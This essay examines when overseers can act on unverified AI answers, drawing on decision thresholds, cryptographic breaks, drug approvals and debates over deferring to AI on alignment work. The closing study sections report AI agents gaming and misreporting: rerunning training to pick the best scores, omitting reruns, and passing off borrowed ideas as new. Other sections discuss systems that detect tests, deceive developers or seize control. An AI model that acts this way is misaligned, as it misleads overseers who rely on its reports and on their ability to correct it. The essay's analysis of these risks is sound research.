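A system may also behave differently if it recognizes a test. Kutasov and colleagues used models from before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario so that the models couldn't have read about it, but newer models might have. Reading a model's written reasoning may once have been a fair way to notice that it knew it was being tested, but Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

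Researchers can partly get around these problems by recording a system's answers to open questions now and grading them once the truth is known. They already grade forecasts and predicted protein structures this way. Nobody, including the experts and the developer, knows the correct answers when the system responds. But the questions that get settled first are likely to be the more checkable ones, so a system's score on them is again least informative about the questions that stay open longest.

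## When acting before verification is worth the risk

Even strong evidence leaves some chance that an unchecked answer is wrong. Whether an overseer should act on it depends on the stakes and on how much time and effort it would take to check first.

### The threshold rule

Suppose an answer is right with probability *p*. Acting on it gains *B* if it is right and loses *L* if it is wrong, while doing nothing gains and loses nothing. The expected value of acting is

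*pB* − (1 − *p*)*L*,

which is above zero only when

*p* > *L*/(*B* + *L*).

If *B* is 1 and *L* is 9, the overseer should act only if the answer is more than 90% likely to be right. At 95%, acting has an expected value of 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.50.

Thresholds can also be very low. Suppose a family in Kingston can spend $500 to board up its windows, which will prevent $10,000 of damage if a hurricane hits. Then *L* is $500 and *B* is $9,500, so the family should board up if the chance of a hit is above 5%. It does not need a very accurate forecast to decide.

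The overseer may also be able to verify the answer first, which reduces the payoff by *c*. If the check is always correct, the overseer then acts only on a right answer and expects *pB* − *c*, or 0.95 − *c* in the example. Checking first is better than acting at once when *c* is less than (1 − *p*)*L*, which is 0.45 in the example.

Below the threshold, the alternative to checking is doing nothing, so a check is worth doing if it costs less than *pB*. With *B* at 1 and *L* at 9, the figures are:

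| Chance the answer is right | Value of acting now | Most that a check is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −4.00 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0 | 0.90 |
| 95% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 99% | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 99.9% | 0.99 | 0.009 |

A check is most valuable when confidence in an answer is right at the threshold for acting, because the overseer is then least sure whether to act. If that threshold is 90%, checking an AI system's answers becomes more valuable as its accuracy rises from 50% to 90%, and less valuable above that. A check that catches half of the wrong answers and never rejects a right one is worth half as much as a perfect check to an overseer who would otherwise have acted.

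### Delay, reversal and repetition

The benefit of acting may shrink while the overseer checks. If only half of it is left when the check is finished, checking first yields 0.475 minus the resources the check uses. Acting now yields 0.50, so the overseer should act at once even if the check uses no resources.

Sometimes an overseer can find out whether an AI's conclusion is right just by waiting. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that the prospect of learning more is an extra reason to put off anything irreversible, such as damming a valley. People who wait can still build the dam later, when they know more about whether it is worth losing the valley.

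Being able to undo a mistake lowers the threshold. If the overseer can recover 80% of the loss, *L* falls from 9 to 1.8 and the threshold falls from 90% to 64%. But this assumes that someone notices the mistake. If half the mistakes go unnoticed, the average loss is 5.4 and the threshold is 84%. A convincing wrong answer is therefore more dangerous than an obviously wrong one, even when both are equally easy to undo.

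Repeated use can make a check much more valuable. If the overseer will rely on the same answer a thousand times, one check covers every use and is worth up to 450. A thousand different answers each need their own check. If their errors are independent, acting on all of them unchecked will gain close to 500. If one shared flaw could make them all wrong together, the expected gain is still 500, but there is a 5% chance of losing 9,000, and the expected value does not account for whether the overseer could survive that loss.

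The overseer may also be unsure about *p*. For a single decision, only the average value of *p* matters. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a system's track record applies to the question. If it applies, the system is right 99% of the time, and if not, half the time. The average is 89.2%, just below the threshold, so the overseer should not act. But if the overseer could first find out whether the track record applies, they would act only when it does, for an expected gain of 0.72. Finding out whether a question resembles the tested ones may take far less work than checking the answer.

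### When the loss is catastrophic

If *L* is a million and *B* is 1, the overseer needs to be 99.9999% sure. To support that level of confidence, an audit would need about three million checks without finding an error, and the result would still depend on the audit's assumptions.

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made a related point in 2010 about arguments that particle colliders are safe. Suppose an argument puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, in which case the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. The total chance is then about one in a million, almost all of it from the possible flaw. Making the original calculation more precise would hardly change the total.

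The mathematician Abraham Wald's minimax rule is to choose the option whose worst case is least bad, which doesn't require probabilities like these. Jeffrey's *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) calls it "the counsel of extreme conservatism or pessimism." With *B* at 1 and *L* at 9, the rule forbids acting however likely the answer is to be right. It is not much help when doing nothing could also be disastrous, as when a government has to decide whether to release a vaccine during an epidemic. Reducing the possible loss, for instance by trying the action on a small scale first, usually seems more promising than trying to settle *p* to six decimal places.

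### Rudner and Jeffrey on accepting a hypothesis

The threshold rule is about acting, but some philosophers think the stakes matter even when a scientist only accepts a hypothesis. Rudner (1953) argues in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that because evidence never completely verifies a scientific hypothesis, a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on "how serious a mistake would be." People should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Philosophers now call the chance of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one inductive risk.

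Rudner argued that scientists can't avoid this problem by reporting the probability and letting other people decide what to do. In his view, a scientist who reports a probability of *p* has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is *p*, which raises the same problem.

Jeffrey defended the objection. Suppose tests make it fairly likely that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. That may be enough to justify inoculating pet monkeys but not children. The hypothesis is the same in both cases and doesn't specify the vaccine's use, so the harm from wrongly accepting it can vary. The problem is even clearer for scientific laws, which people use in many different decisions. Jeffrey concluded that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept or reject them.

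Jeffrey seems right that the person who acts should judge the stakes. An AI system that gives a calibrated probability can serve both the pediatrician and the monkey's owner. But Rudner's point is hard to avoid entirely, because somebody has to decide how many tests to run before reporting anything. If a developer trains a system to answer only when it is fairly sure, the developer has chosen a confidence threshold for every user, including users with much more to lose.

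### When to stop checking an AI draft

In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) treats checking as a matter of degree and asks when a worker should stop checking. The discussion so far has assumed that an overseer either checks or doesn't.

In the model, an AI draft contains an error with probability *q*. If there is one, a worker who reads steadily takes *κ* minutes on average to find it, and the chance of not yet having found it after *V* minutes is e^(−*V*/*κ*). Fixing an error takes *R* minutes, while an error that gets through costs *C* minutes later on. Another minute of checking finds an error with probability *q*e^(−*V*/*κ*)/*κ* and saves *C* − *R* minutes each time it does. The worker should stop when that minute no longer pays for itself, which happens when

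*q*e^(−*V*/*κ*) = *κ*/(*C* − *R*).

The left side is the chance that the draft still contains an error. With *κ* = 5, *R* = 10 and *C* = 600, the right side is about 0.85%. If the AI makes errors in 10% of drafts, the worker should check each draft for about 12 minutes. If it makes errors in 1%, the check should take less than a minute. In both cases, 0.85% of drafts go out with an error. A better AI therefore makes the work faster but no more accurate, until its error rate falls below 0.85% and checking is no longer worthwhile.

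Trusting the AI too much wastes more time than trusting it too little. A worker who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are appears to save about 12 minutes per draft, but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the extra errors are discovered. A worker who thinks errors are ten times more common than they are loses only 7 minutes.

Lijo tested part of this on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked financial briefs containing nine figures each. The instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 600 minutes, so a full check saved time on average if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error. The reviewer nearly always checked either every figure or none, and switched between the two near that threshold. When 30% of the drafts contained an error but the instructions gave the rate as 3%, 22.5% of briefs went out with a wrong figure, compared with none when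 the instructions gave the true rate. A warning to treat the 3% as unverified hardly helped, since in 26 of 40 reviews the reviewer wrote that the rate was unverified and then checked nothing.

This was one model working with planted errors and explicit prices, so it is weak evidence about people. But it shows that a reviewer can follow the threshold rule quite well and still do badly because someone gave it the wrong *p*.

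### HAWK and the value of public attack

Cryptographers act on unproved conjectures all the time. Nobody has proved that the public-key encryption in everyday use is secure, so its users rely on the fact that many capable people have tried to break it and failed. *PQ KEM Security Considerations*, from CFRG, a research group that advises on internet standards, asks for safety documents only on schemes that have had substantial public cryptanalysis.

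HAWK was a scheme for digital signatures, which let a browser confirm, for example, that it has reached a genuine website. Its designers meant it to withstand quantum computers, and it was a candidate for a US standard. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that HAWK had survived two years of expert review when Claude Mythos Preview found a much better attack in 60 hours. The attack cut the expected work needed to break the smallest version from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. Larger versions were still impractical to break, but restoring their intended strength would have required doubling the key size. HAWK's team confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme the next day, according to The Hacker News (2026).

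The mistake did little damage because nobody had deployed HAWK. Using it two years earlier would have helped only a little, since other signature schemes already existed, but replacing it afterwards would have been expensive.

The two years of review were weaker evidence than they seemed. Leiden University (2026) reports that Daan van Gent, a cryptographer who had been working on an attack, believes only one modest step was missing. Surviving two years of attacks by human experts also does not show that a scheme would survive a few days of attack by AI, because the change from human to AI attackers is a kind of distribution shift.

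HAWK also had a security proof, which showed that forging a signature was at least as hard as solving a certain mathematical puzzle. Claude wrote a *Summary of the HAWK attack*, which the author of the blog Cryptography Engineering posted with a warning about possible errors. The summary explains that the proof is still correct, but the puzzle was easier than people had thought.

### Margins and replaceable parts

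Cryptographers build in a margin because estimates of difficulty can be wrong. AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, uses ten rounds of scrambling in its 128-bit version. Mythos Preview also made the best attacks on a seven-round version 200 to 800 times faster, but the full cipher remains unbroken.

A larger surprise tested the safety margin of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two cryptographic standards meant to resist quantum computers. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that Claude had found for some of the mathematical problems behind them. It becomes far faster than any earlier method as those problems grow. But The Hacker News' *Claude AI Finds Quantum Attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA Math* (2026) reports that 21 independent cryptographers found no practical threat. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions in use. The standards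 had enough margin that they did not depend on experts' beliefs about how the difficulty grows, which turned out to be wrong.

Being able to replace a scheme matters too. In December the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to move to the new standards faster. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the agency's advisory treated replaceability as equal in importance to strength. The agency mentioned recent discoveries by AI companies but gave no details. On December 5, OpenAI published a joint statement with Anthropic saying that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies will not publish their methods but will switch their own systems by mid-2027.

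Most engineers have to act on an AI finding that they can't check. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda's inference that common 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. This is an educated guess, but engineers don't need certainty to decide. US federal agencies already have to switch by 2030, so a false alarm would mainly cost them the expense of hurrying. If hurrying costs an organization $1 million and would prevent $10 million in losses if the warning is right, it should hurry when the warning has more than a 10% chance of being right. Some of the harm from waiting also can't be undone, because adversaries are recording encrypted data now to read later.

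Other alarms warranted the opposite response. In May 2026 a paper claimed to break ML-KEM, HAWK and two other schemes. *A New Paper Claims to Break ML-KEM, Falcon, Hawk, and NTRU* (2026) reports that two experts found fatal flaws, including that the supposed attack on ML-KEM did not depend on the secret key. A draft in July seemed to threaten the same family of schemes, but other researchers refuted its argument about two weeks later, according to Keyfactor. Anyone who had gone back to elliptic curves in response would have left a sound scheme for one that now looks weaker. Many systems avoid this choice by combining an elliptic-curve key with an ML-KEM key, so that an attacker has to break both.

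### Drugs approved before the final trial

Drug regulators also act before verification, under formal rules. Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has granted accelerated approval to some drugs for serious diseases based on a surrogate measure, such as whether a tumor shrinks, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit, such as longer life. The company must then run a confirmatory trial, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if the trial fails.

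Surrogates can be badly misleading. In the 1980s doctors gave certain drugs to heart attack survivors to suppress irregular heartbeats, which predict sudden death. The drugs suppressed them, but in a trial of two of the drugs, 63 of 755 patients taking them died, compared with 26 of 743 taking a placebo.

In 2024, Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff published a study of 46 accelerated approvals for cancer drugs from 2013 to 2017. After more than five years, 20 of the 46 (43%) had shown a clinical benefit in a confirmatory trial. The FDA had nevertheless converted 29 to regular approval. Companies had withdrawn ten, and seven were still unresolved.

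If such a drug had a 43% chance of working, approving it early would be worthwhile as long as the harm from a useless drug was less than about three quarters of the benefit from one that works. That might well be true for patients with no other treatment. But 43% is a rough figure, because a trial can miss a real benefit and some of the trials had not finished.

Reversing a decision can take longer than the rules suggest. The FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011. Its confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023. A 2022 law lets the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and also speeds up withdrawal. An overseer who plans to act now and correct mistakes later would be wise to first arrange the check and decide who can stop the action.

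Similarly, the FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI evidence for drugs bases the risk of using a model on how much a decision relies on it and how serious a wrong decision would be. In one example, a model is the only basis for deciding which trial participants can skip 24-hour monitoring for a life-threatening reaction, so the risk is high. In another, a model checks how full vials are, but the company also tests samples before release, so the risk is lower. The guidance does not cover AI that only helps discover drugs, which makes sense because later trials will test those drugs.

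*The Open-Box Fallacy*, an anonymous 2026 paper, proposes licensing each use of an AI system separately, with monitoring and a way to revoke permission. A system would need all six such safeguards to get a license. The paper cites a review in which only 9.0% of documents for FDA-approved AI medical devices included a forward-looking study of how the device performed after approval. Without such studies, a regulator that can reverse a decision may never learn that it should.

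### Theorems with an "if"

Mathematicians can use a conjecture without claiming that it is true, by stating it as a condition. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld proved that if the Riemann hypothesis is true, the number of primes up to *x* differs from li(*x*) by less than √*x* log *x*/(8π) whenever *x* is at least 2,657. The 2026 proof of the hypothesis made his bound unconditional, and no one had to redo his work.

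It matters exactly which unproven assumption a result depends on. Also in 1976, Gary Miller published a fast test for whether a number is prime, which is certain to be correct if a generalized Riemann hypothesis is true. Proving the original Riemann hypothesis would not be enough, because the generalized one also covers many related functions. In 2002, Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found a fast test that needs no such assumption.

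Stating that a result depends on a conjecture also limits the damage if the conjecture fails. If the Exponential Time Hypothesis were refuted, researchers could identify the results that assume it and so need new support.

Occasionally a conclusion holds whether or not the unverified assumption behind it is true. Carl Friedrich Gauss conjectured that class numbers, which measure how badly unique factorization fails in certain number systems, eventually grow beyond any limit. Erich Hecke showed that this follows if a generalized Riemann hypothesis is true, and by 1934 other mathematicians had shown that it also follows if the hypothesis is false. Overseers can look for actions that similarly work whether or not an AI's unchecked conclusion is correct. Using two kinds of encryption key together comes close, because it protects data if either scheme is sound.

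A theorem that depends on an unproven hypothesis is riskier to use than to state. A company that relies on Miller's test to choose its encryption keys is betting that the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true, at least for the numbers it tests, even if the paper presents its result as conditional.

### Choosing what to check first

AI systems now produce claims much faster than people can check them. Mythos Preview took a week to find its attack on seven-round AES, and two Anthropic researchers took nearly a month to become confident it was correct. The HAWK attack was much easier to check because people could run it from start to finish.

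*The Verification Bottleneck* proposes using prediction markets, statistical thresholds and searches for anomalies to rank claims for checking, and giving each claim a status based on how deeply people have checked it. These tools mostly estimate how likely a claim is to be wrong, but an overseer also needs to know how much harm an error would do. If a claim is 60% likely to be right and an error would do 5 units of harm, checking it is worth at most 2 units. If another is 99% likely to be right but an error would do 1,000 units of harm, checking it can be worth 10. Ranking by doubt alone would wrongly put the first claim ahead of the second. Claims that many others depend on should also move up the list, since one check protects all of them.

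Software can help sort out which claims people need to check. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) tested ways of checking whether numbers in AI-written papers came from the sources given for them. A strict program certified only about a third of the traceable claims. A language model accepted nearly all of them, but also accepted 19 of the 53 untraceable claims. Of the 52 claims that both accepted, 51 were traceable. The paper recommends using the program to certify what it can, and the model only to sort the rest for human review.

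The program's failure to certify a claim is not evidence that the claim is false, so a status label needs more than two values. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) uses three, because a choice between "supported" and "refuted" misclassifies claims when the evidence is incomplete or conflicting. *Ethical LLM-Assisted Research* (2026) distinguishes between finishing the checks on a claim and accepting it. If the checks give a mixed result, a researcher can still report it as long as the uncertainty is clear.

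Labels like these would help most if they named the missing check, as a conditional theorem does. A reader who sees "correct if Lemma 4 holds" knows what to check, while "provisional" can stay on a claim for years, as it did with Makena. If claims are ranked for checking by an AI system's stated confidence, training that penalizes failed checks could teach the system to express the most confidence in its weakest claims, so that they are checked last. Checking a few claims at random would help expose this.

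## Deferring to AI on questions that may never be checked

Ranking claims for checking helps only if somebody can check them. An overseer might ask an AI system how to make its successors safe, whether to delay a project, or how to weigh the interests of future people. Often the overseer will have to decide before any experiment or event settles the answer. Experiments on generalization only partly support the assumption that a system that does well on checkable questions will also do well on questions like these.

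Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argued in February 2026 that people may have to defer to AI on such questions anyway.

### Why deference may become unavoidable

Greenblatt's argument is mostly about time. As AI systems improve, a developer who insists on understanding every decision falls further behind developers who don't. Meanwhile, outside threats keep emerging, such as a reckless competitor, terrorists with access to AI, or so much AI-generated material that the public can't tell what is true. A careful company with a lead of a few months could not do all the necessary safety research with human researchers alone. Greenblatt therefore expects it to hand nearly all the work to AI systems, including strategy and the design of their successors. People would keep the power to correct the systems or shut them down, and would still decide long-run questions such as how to govern the world.

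Greenblatt writes that deferring to AI in a rush "poses huge risks" and that buying more time would be much better, but he claims that a developer who can't get more time probably has no better option. The threshold rule for acting on an unchecked answer rests on the assumption that doing nothing is harmless, but here doing nothing may also end in disaster. If deferring had a 70% chance of going well and refusing had a 50% chance, a developer should defer, even though a 30% chance of catastrophe is appalling. Greenblatt accepts that a developer with almost no time left might even have reason to defer to systems that are probably deceiving it.

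The argument depends heavily on time having run out, and developers who want to go ahead have a motive to believe it has. Greenblatt sees this problem too. A company's leaders might prefer a 90% chance of building superintelligent AI themselves, with a 30% chance that it takes over, to a 20% chance of building it safely. Such a company might ignore a trustworthy system's advice to slow down. It might also train the system to stop mentioning the company's recklessness, which would damage the judgment the company was relying on.

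### Honest aims and good judgment

Greenblatt assumes that someone has separately ruled out systems that are secretly plotting against their developers. Even then, a system has to put full effort into work nobody can grade, and today's systems often don't. It also needs good judgment where feedback is poor. It has to notice considerations nobody mentioned, make strategic choices under great uncertainty, and reason well about philosophy.

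Good intentions don't guarantee good judgment. One critic of handing safety work over to AI imagines putting a kind, well-behaved musician in charge of the economy. The musician is sincerely kind but makes terrible decisions, and tests of honesty in familiar situations would not have revealed the problem.

Greenblatt suggests using the judgment of top human experts as the standard. An obvious objection is that the experts disagree. Greenblatt names four people, including Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Nate Soares, who wants to halt the development of superintelligence, and thinks judgment like any of theirs would probably be good enough. There would be so much AI labor available that systems could pursue several approaches at once and settle many disputes by experiment, so poor judgment might make the work five times slower without ruining it. That seems plausible for disputes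 about which method works, but less so for the dispute over whether to continue at all, since an overseer with one system that reasons like Kaplan and another that reasons like Soares would still have to choose between them.

Greenblatt's main hope is that the first systems, though imperfect, will be honest and wise enough to make the next generation more so, and that generation will improve the one after it. He calls the range of starting points from which this works the "Basin of Good Deference." If each generation removes a fifth of the flaws it inherits, about 11% of the original flaws remain after ten generations. If each generation instead adds a fifth, there are about six times as many flaws as at the start.

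Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like this basin exists but unsure how hard it is to get into. He puts the chance that the systems would manage the risks at over 90%, given a good start and a lead of about a month. Most of the difficulty is in getting the good start. Staying in the basin might take almost no extra effort, or ten times as much effort as making the systems more capable.

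For the same reason, Redwood Research recommends deferring to the weakest systems that are good enough. More capable systems are harder to oversee and more likely to hide bad aims. They would also work faster, but people would still need months to prepare for the handover, so the extra speed would save little time.

Testing for good judgment is possible but difficult. A developer could remove recent string theory from a system's training data and see how much of it the system rediscovers, or ask it questions that a research group has answered but never published. A developer could also vary how closely it supervises training and measure how the system's behavior changes on tasks that are harder to check. Greenblatt expects such tests to help developers improve their methods, but not to provide high assurance. In philosophy, graders can't get a highly accurate answer just by spending longer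 on the question, so a system that passes might have learned the graders' mistakes.

### Replacing the human researchers

About a year earlier, the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer had proposed the more modest standard that AI systems be at least as safe as the people they replace. Human oversight may not be worth much by then. If AI agents complete 10,000 four-hour research tasks a day, they do about twenty years of one person's work in that day, and the person who still presses the "approve" button isn't checking any of it. Human overseers also make mistakes, leak secrets and sometimes help the wrong side.

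Clymer's two conditions are that the systems match human researchers in tests and that they behave the same after the handover as before. He thinks it would be odd for a system that isn't faking good behavior to change suddenly if the new work resembles the tests. For work too long to test, he suggests moving in small steps. Systems that people trust with three months of research would build and check systems that can do six months, and so on up to decades. He compares this to a ball in a bowl, which rolls back to the center after a small nudge but falls out after a large one, though nobody knows whether AI systems behave this way.

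A critic pointed out that ten researchers with three months each can't always replace one researcher with six months, because some thinking has to happen in order. Clymer agreed that the scheme was probably inefficient and said he had chosen it because it was simple to discuss.

In September 2026 another writer tried to quantify the case for an early handover. Suppose a company has three months to make conceptual progress that would normally take 25 to 125 years, so it must work 100 to 500 times faster than people do. AI systems might think 50 times faster. Having 100,000 researchers instead of 1,000 might add a factor of 10 to 20, and working around the clock a factor of 3. Multiplied together, these give a speedup of at least 1,500 times, which leaves a wide margin for error. If people had to check all the work, even with help from methods such as debate, the speedup might be only about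 10 times.

The writer concludes that safety researchers should improve AI's conceptual reasoning before its other abilities. A company could then defer to a smaller model that is less able to deceive it, and would have more time for testing. Companies will probably neglect conceptual reasoning, because systems for programming and other work with quick feedback are easier to train and sell.

The plan could backfire, because strategic reasoning also helps anyone planning a coup, and a system with slightly bad aims might discover that they conflict with its developer's. The benefit also disappears if the company trains the largest model it can by a fixed date. The writer warns that the model does not make the original argument more rigorous. In a discussion of the scenario *AI 2040*, one of its writers also favored leaving philosophical problems to AI, but agreed that making AI good enough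 at philosophy may be very difficult and may not happen by default.

### When the judges can't tell good advice from bad

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of superintelligent AI, doubts that anyone can train a system to give good advice about alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend). Ordinary training works when people can recognize a solution, even if they can't find one, because they can reward good answers and the system learns to produce more of them. If people can't tell good alignment proposals from bad ones, training on their verdicts will produce proposals that exploit the flaws in their judgment.

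Yudkowsky's example is Open Philanthropy, a foundation that paid for much of the early work on AI safety. Suppose that in 2020 it wanted an AI system that would tell it honestly whether its belief in human-level AI around 2050 was groundless. It can train the system only on its own writings and judgments. Whenever it holds an essay contest for criticism, the judges give the prize to someone who says the danger is even smaller than the foundation thinks. It is hard to see how training on such judgments could produce a system that correctly disagrees with the judges. Yudkowsky says his own institute would have the same problem. He compares long, complicated solutions to designs for perpetual motion machines, whose complexity hides the step that can't work.

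This objection applies even if the system has no bad aims. The system would give advice that the judges found convincing, so they would have no reason to look further. Something similar happened on a small scale when researchers trained models on the verdicts of hurried judges, who then accepted more wrong answers.

Clymer replies that developers should reward a system for how it changes its mind, not for the conclusions it reaches. A judge with mistaken beliefs about AI may still recognize whether a system looks for relevant evidence and weighs it correctly. The system could then reason for much longer than any person and reach conclusions the judge would never have reached.

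This answer has merit, since a statistician can often recognize a badly designed study without knowing what a good one would find. But people also tend to rate reasoning more highly when it reaches the conclusion they expected. The judges in Yudkowsky's example would probably have admired the reasoning in the reassuring essays. Clymer's approach works only if judges are much better at recognizing good reasoning than at forming correct opinions, and if the habits they reward persist through decades' worth of thinking that they never see.

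### No room for mistakes

Even if the judges are good and the system does well in every test, the tests can't include the situations that matter most, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out. A developer can safely test how a system behaves when it has little power. But testing whether it would seize control when it could means giving it a real chance to do so, and if it fails, the developer may not get another try. Carlsmith calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes."

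On its own, this might not be so hard. Carlsmith is confident that his friend Bob wouldn't kill him, although Bob has never had a good opportunity, and engineers landed people on the moon at the first attempt. With AI, several things make it harder:

- People may misjudge a system's behavior even in safe tests, and so reward lying or cheating that they failed to notice.
- They may recognize bad behavior and still be unable to train it out.
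- They can't create some situations in advance, such as a world in which someone has cured cancer, and they can run only a few tests that take months.
- The system may be working against the tests.
- Nobody understands well how the system reaches its decisions.

The problem also returns with each more capable generation. This weakens the hope that early systems will improve later ones, because every step is untested. If each step independently has a 95% chance of going well, the chance that ten in a row go well is about 60%. However, each success provides some evidence that the method works, and trustworthy systems could help with the next step.

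Carlsmith is more optimistic than this list suggests. Developers can put an AI system through an enormous number of situations and change one detail at a time, which psychologists can't do with people. He thinks AI systems may soon undergo more testing than people do, even for positions of great trust. Faulty training may also produce a system that sometimes cheats but wouldn't try to take over. Nearly any sensible set of instructions forbids sabotage and seizing power, so a system that reliably follows instructions wouldn't do either.

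These are better reasons to expect that a system won't seize power than to expect that its advice will be good. A system can follow every instruction and still recommend a disastrous strategy. But people who follow bad advice from an otherwise safe system can usually try again, unless they have done something irreversible.

### Advice that makes predictions

Another reply to Yudkowsky is that much advice contains forecasts, so it becomes easier to check with time. AI companies could have their systems follow up with users six weeks after advising them, ask what worked, and train on the answers. The grades advice receives in training would then depend less on how convincing it sounded.

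A prediction can come true even if the strategy behind it is bad. Suppose an overseer thinks a strategy has a 50% chance of being sound. In the memo proposing it, the AI system predicts that a rival will sign a safety agreement by June, which is 80% likely if the strategy is sound and 60% likely if it isn't. If the rival signs, the chance that the strategy is sound rises only to 57%. It would take about ten successful, independent predictions like this to raise it to 95%. An overseer should therefore ask for predictions that would probably fail if the system's advice were wrong, because a system that optimizes for looking good will, if allowed to choose, make predictions that are likely to come true either way.

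People also have to write the forecasts down as probabilities. One reader objected to Yudkowsky's example because the foundation's 2020 report, by Ajeya Cotra, gave about a 15% chance of such AI before 2036. If the technology arrives early, anyone who remembers only the median date, around 2050, will think the report did much worse than it did. With an arrival before 2036, the report's Brier score on that question would be 0.72, clearly worse than the 0.36 for someone who said 40%. But one outcome is weak evidence about whose judgment to trust next time.

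Some advice, such as a judgment that an explanation of how a model works is conceptually sound, yields no useful predictions. The person who suggested that advice be scored later said that most of the work Greenblatt wants to hand over to AI falls into this category. Waiting even six months to check advice is too long for a company with a three-month lead. A system that had learned to flag uncertain answers would still help, because people could spend their limited time on those.

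### How science gets there

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger compares the problem to the history of science, in which societies have repeatedly reached truths that nobody could verify at first. Hubinger describes four ways this happens and suggests how to use each of them in training AI:

| In science | In training AI |
|---|---|
| Experiments and practical problems show which ideas work | Reward systems for measurable results |
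| Researchers judge one another's work | Reward systems for answers that graders or debate judges prefer |
| People who care about a problem work on it for years and share what they find | Let systems think for a long time, then train them on what they learned |
| Investors back ideas before the results are in | Train systems to forecast, and reward ideas that would change the forecasts |

Hubinger is skeptical of peer review, because whole fields have learned to produce publishable results that nobody can reproduce. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe how NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, twice gave the same papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on roughly a quarter of the papers, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. Hubinger prefers both patient, good-faith work and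 markets, which reward a good idea before its results arrive.

Neither markets nor peer review seems to help much with philosophy. One reader pointed out that philosophy has no experiments, so a market would have no results to pay out on. If peer review is also unreliable, the remaining option is patient work in good faith, which requires AI systems that are already honest and good at philosophy. Other readers, some of them former researchers, thought science stays honest mainly because it attracts unusually honest people, and that its incentives make those people less honest.

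Science can also take decades to correct a mistake. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents drift, and most geologists rejected the idea until the 1960s. Anyone who deferred to the experts in 1930 would have been wrong, and could only have waited for them to correct the mistake. The history of science is a good reason to think that a community of AI systems could eventually reach the truth about questions nobody can check today, but a weaker reason to trust what they conclude in the first three months, especially if they are copies of one model and share its blind spots.

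### Research run by AI agents

AI systems already run research projects, so people can test the systems' judgment on questions that experts can at least partly assess. Kirgis and colleagues gave the main questions of two unpublished papers to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting distribution shift in models that work on tables of data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments. The papers' original authors then graded the results as if reviewing them for a conference.

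They rejected both, with scores of 1 and 2 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, which most of the project's collaborators hadn't expected. But the agents lacked judgment. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a handful of ways to detect distribution shift, found that none worked, and concluded that no signal of that kind could help. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap."

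An AI reviewer had made much the same objection before the paper was finished. The agents had requested reviews from copies of the model, which never recommended acceptance and caught many of the flaws that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. AI may therefore be better at criticizing research than at directing it. But both papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognized a good one.

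Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. The graders had also already answered the questions in their own way. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways. But Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results. The agents mostly started with bold claims and dropped them when the evidence contradicted them.

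Owen and Bye (2026) at Epoch AI report less reassuring results in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* They asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a new training technique and compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on specialized chips. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or a more generous 35% if we ignore how much its technique slowed training. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

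Both models overstated what they had achieved. They repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores, although they acknowledged in their reasoning that this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints." It mentioned them only in passing in its report, and Sol left its reruns out. The inflation can be large. If a useless method's scores typically vary by one point from run to run, the best of ten runs will beat the average by about 1.5 points. Both models also presented borrowed ideas as new. Few of the statements in the reports were strictly false, so a reader would have had to go through the experiments to find the problem.

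It isn't clear why one study found overstatement and the other didn't. Owen and Bye's agents were trying to raise a score, which may have encouraged overstatement more than a reviewer's opinion did, but the models and tasks also differed. Newer models did somewhat better on Owen and Bye's task but still didn't match the human method, even though their training data probably described it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding that method, and it didn't mention the source in its report.

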